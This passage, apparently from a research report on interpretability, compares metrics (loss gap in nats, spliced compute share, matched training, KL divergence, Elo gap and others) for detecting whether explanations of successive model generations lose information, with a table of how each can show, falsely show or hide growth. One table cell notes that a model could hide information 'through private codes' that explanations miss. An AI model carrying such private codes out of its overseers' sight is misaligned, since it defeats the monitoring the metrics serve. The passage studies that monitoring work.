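Matched training gives the most direct evidence of a trend, but each new data point requires training at least two models. Splicing takes less compute, so a developer could use it as a warning system, reporting the gap in nats and the share of compute retained for every generation. The developer could also test each generation on problems that the previous one couldn't solve. If the share of compute retained or the score on these problems fell, training matched models could show whether the vocabulary caused the drop.

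| Metric | Can it show growth? | Can it show false growth? | Can it hide growth? | What does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of loss recovered | Only if the gap in nats grows substantially | Yes, if the ablated loss falls between generations | Yes, when the reference curve flattens | All three raw losses |
| Loss gap in nats | Yes, as information lost per token | Yes, if later encoders get less effort | Yes, if the cost grows only in compute | The same text, tokenizer and encoder effort |
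| Share of compute retained, from splicing | Yes, as a falling share | Yes, with weak encoders or a badly fitted curve | Yes, if the lost abilities barely affect loss | A reference curve for each generation |
| Matched training | Yes, most directly | Yes, if developers improve only the ordinary models | Yes, if information bypasses the concepts | Five or more budgets and repeated runs |
| Completeness score | Yes, on tasks with many errors | Yes, with weaker decoders or finer classes | Yes, as accuracy approaches 100% | Similar decoders, error rates and harder tasks |
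| KL divergence from the model's own predictions | Yes, in nats | Yes, with weaker decoders | Yes, if concept scores leak information | A limit on the bits each score can carry |
| Variance explained by written explanations | Only weakly | Yes, if later versions get less training | Yes, through private codes | Spliced losses and an independent reader |
| Performance on frontier tasks | Yes, as lost abilities | Yes, if lucky successes set the baseline | Yes, if the tasks are too easy | New problems and repeated attempts |
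| Elo gap | Yes, in games | Yes, if developers tune only one version | Yes, if most games are draws | Equal tuning and suitable starting positions |
| Latents needed for a given error | No, it shows only that the dictionary must grow | Yes, if larger models use more familiar concepts | Yes, if a few unnamed latents become essential | Accurate names for the latents |
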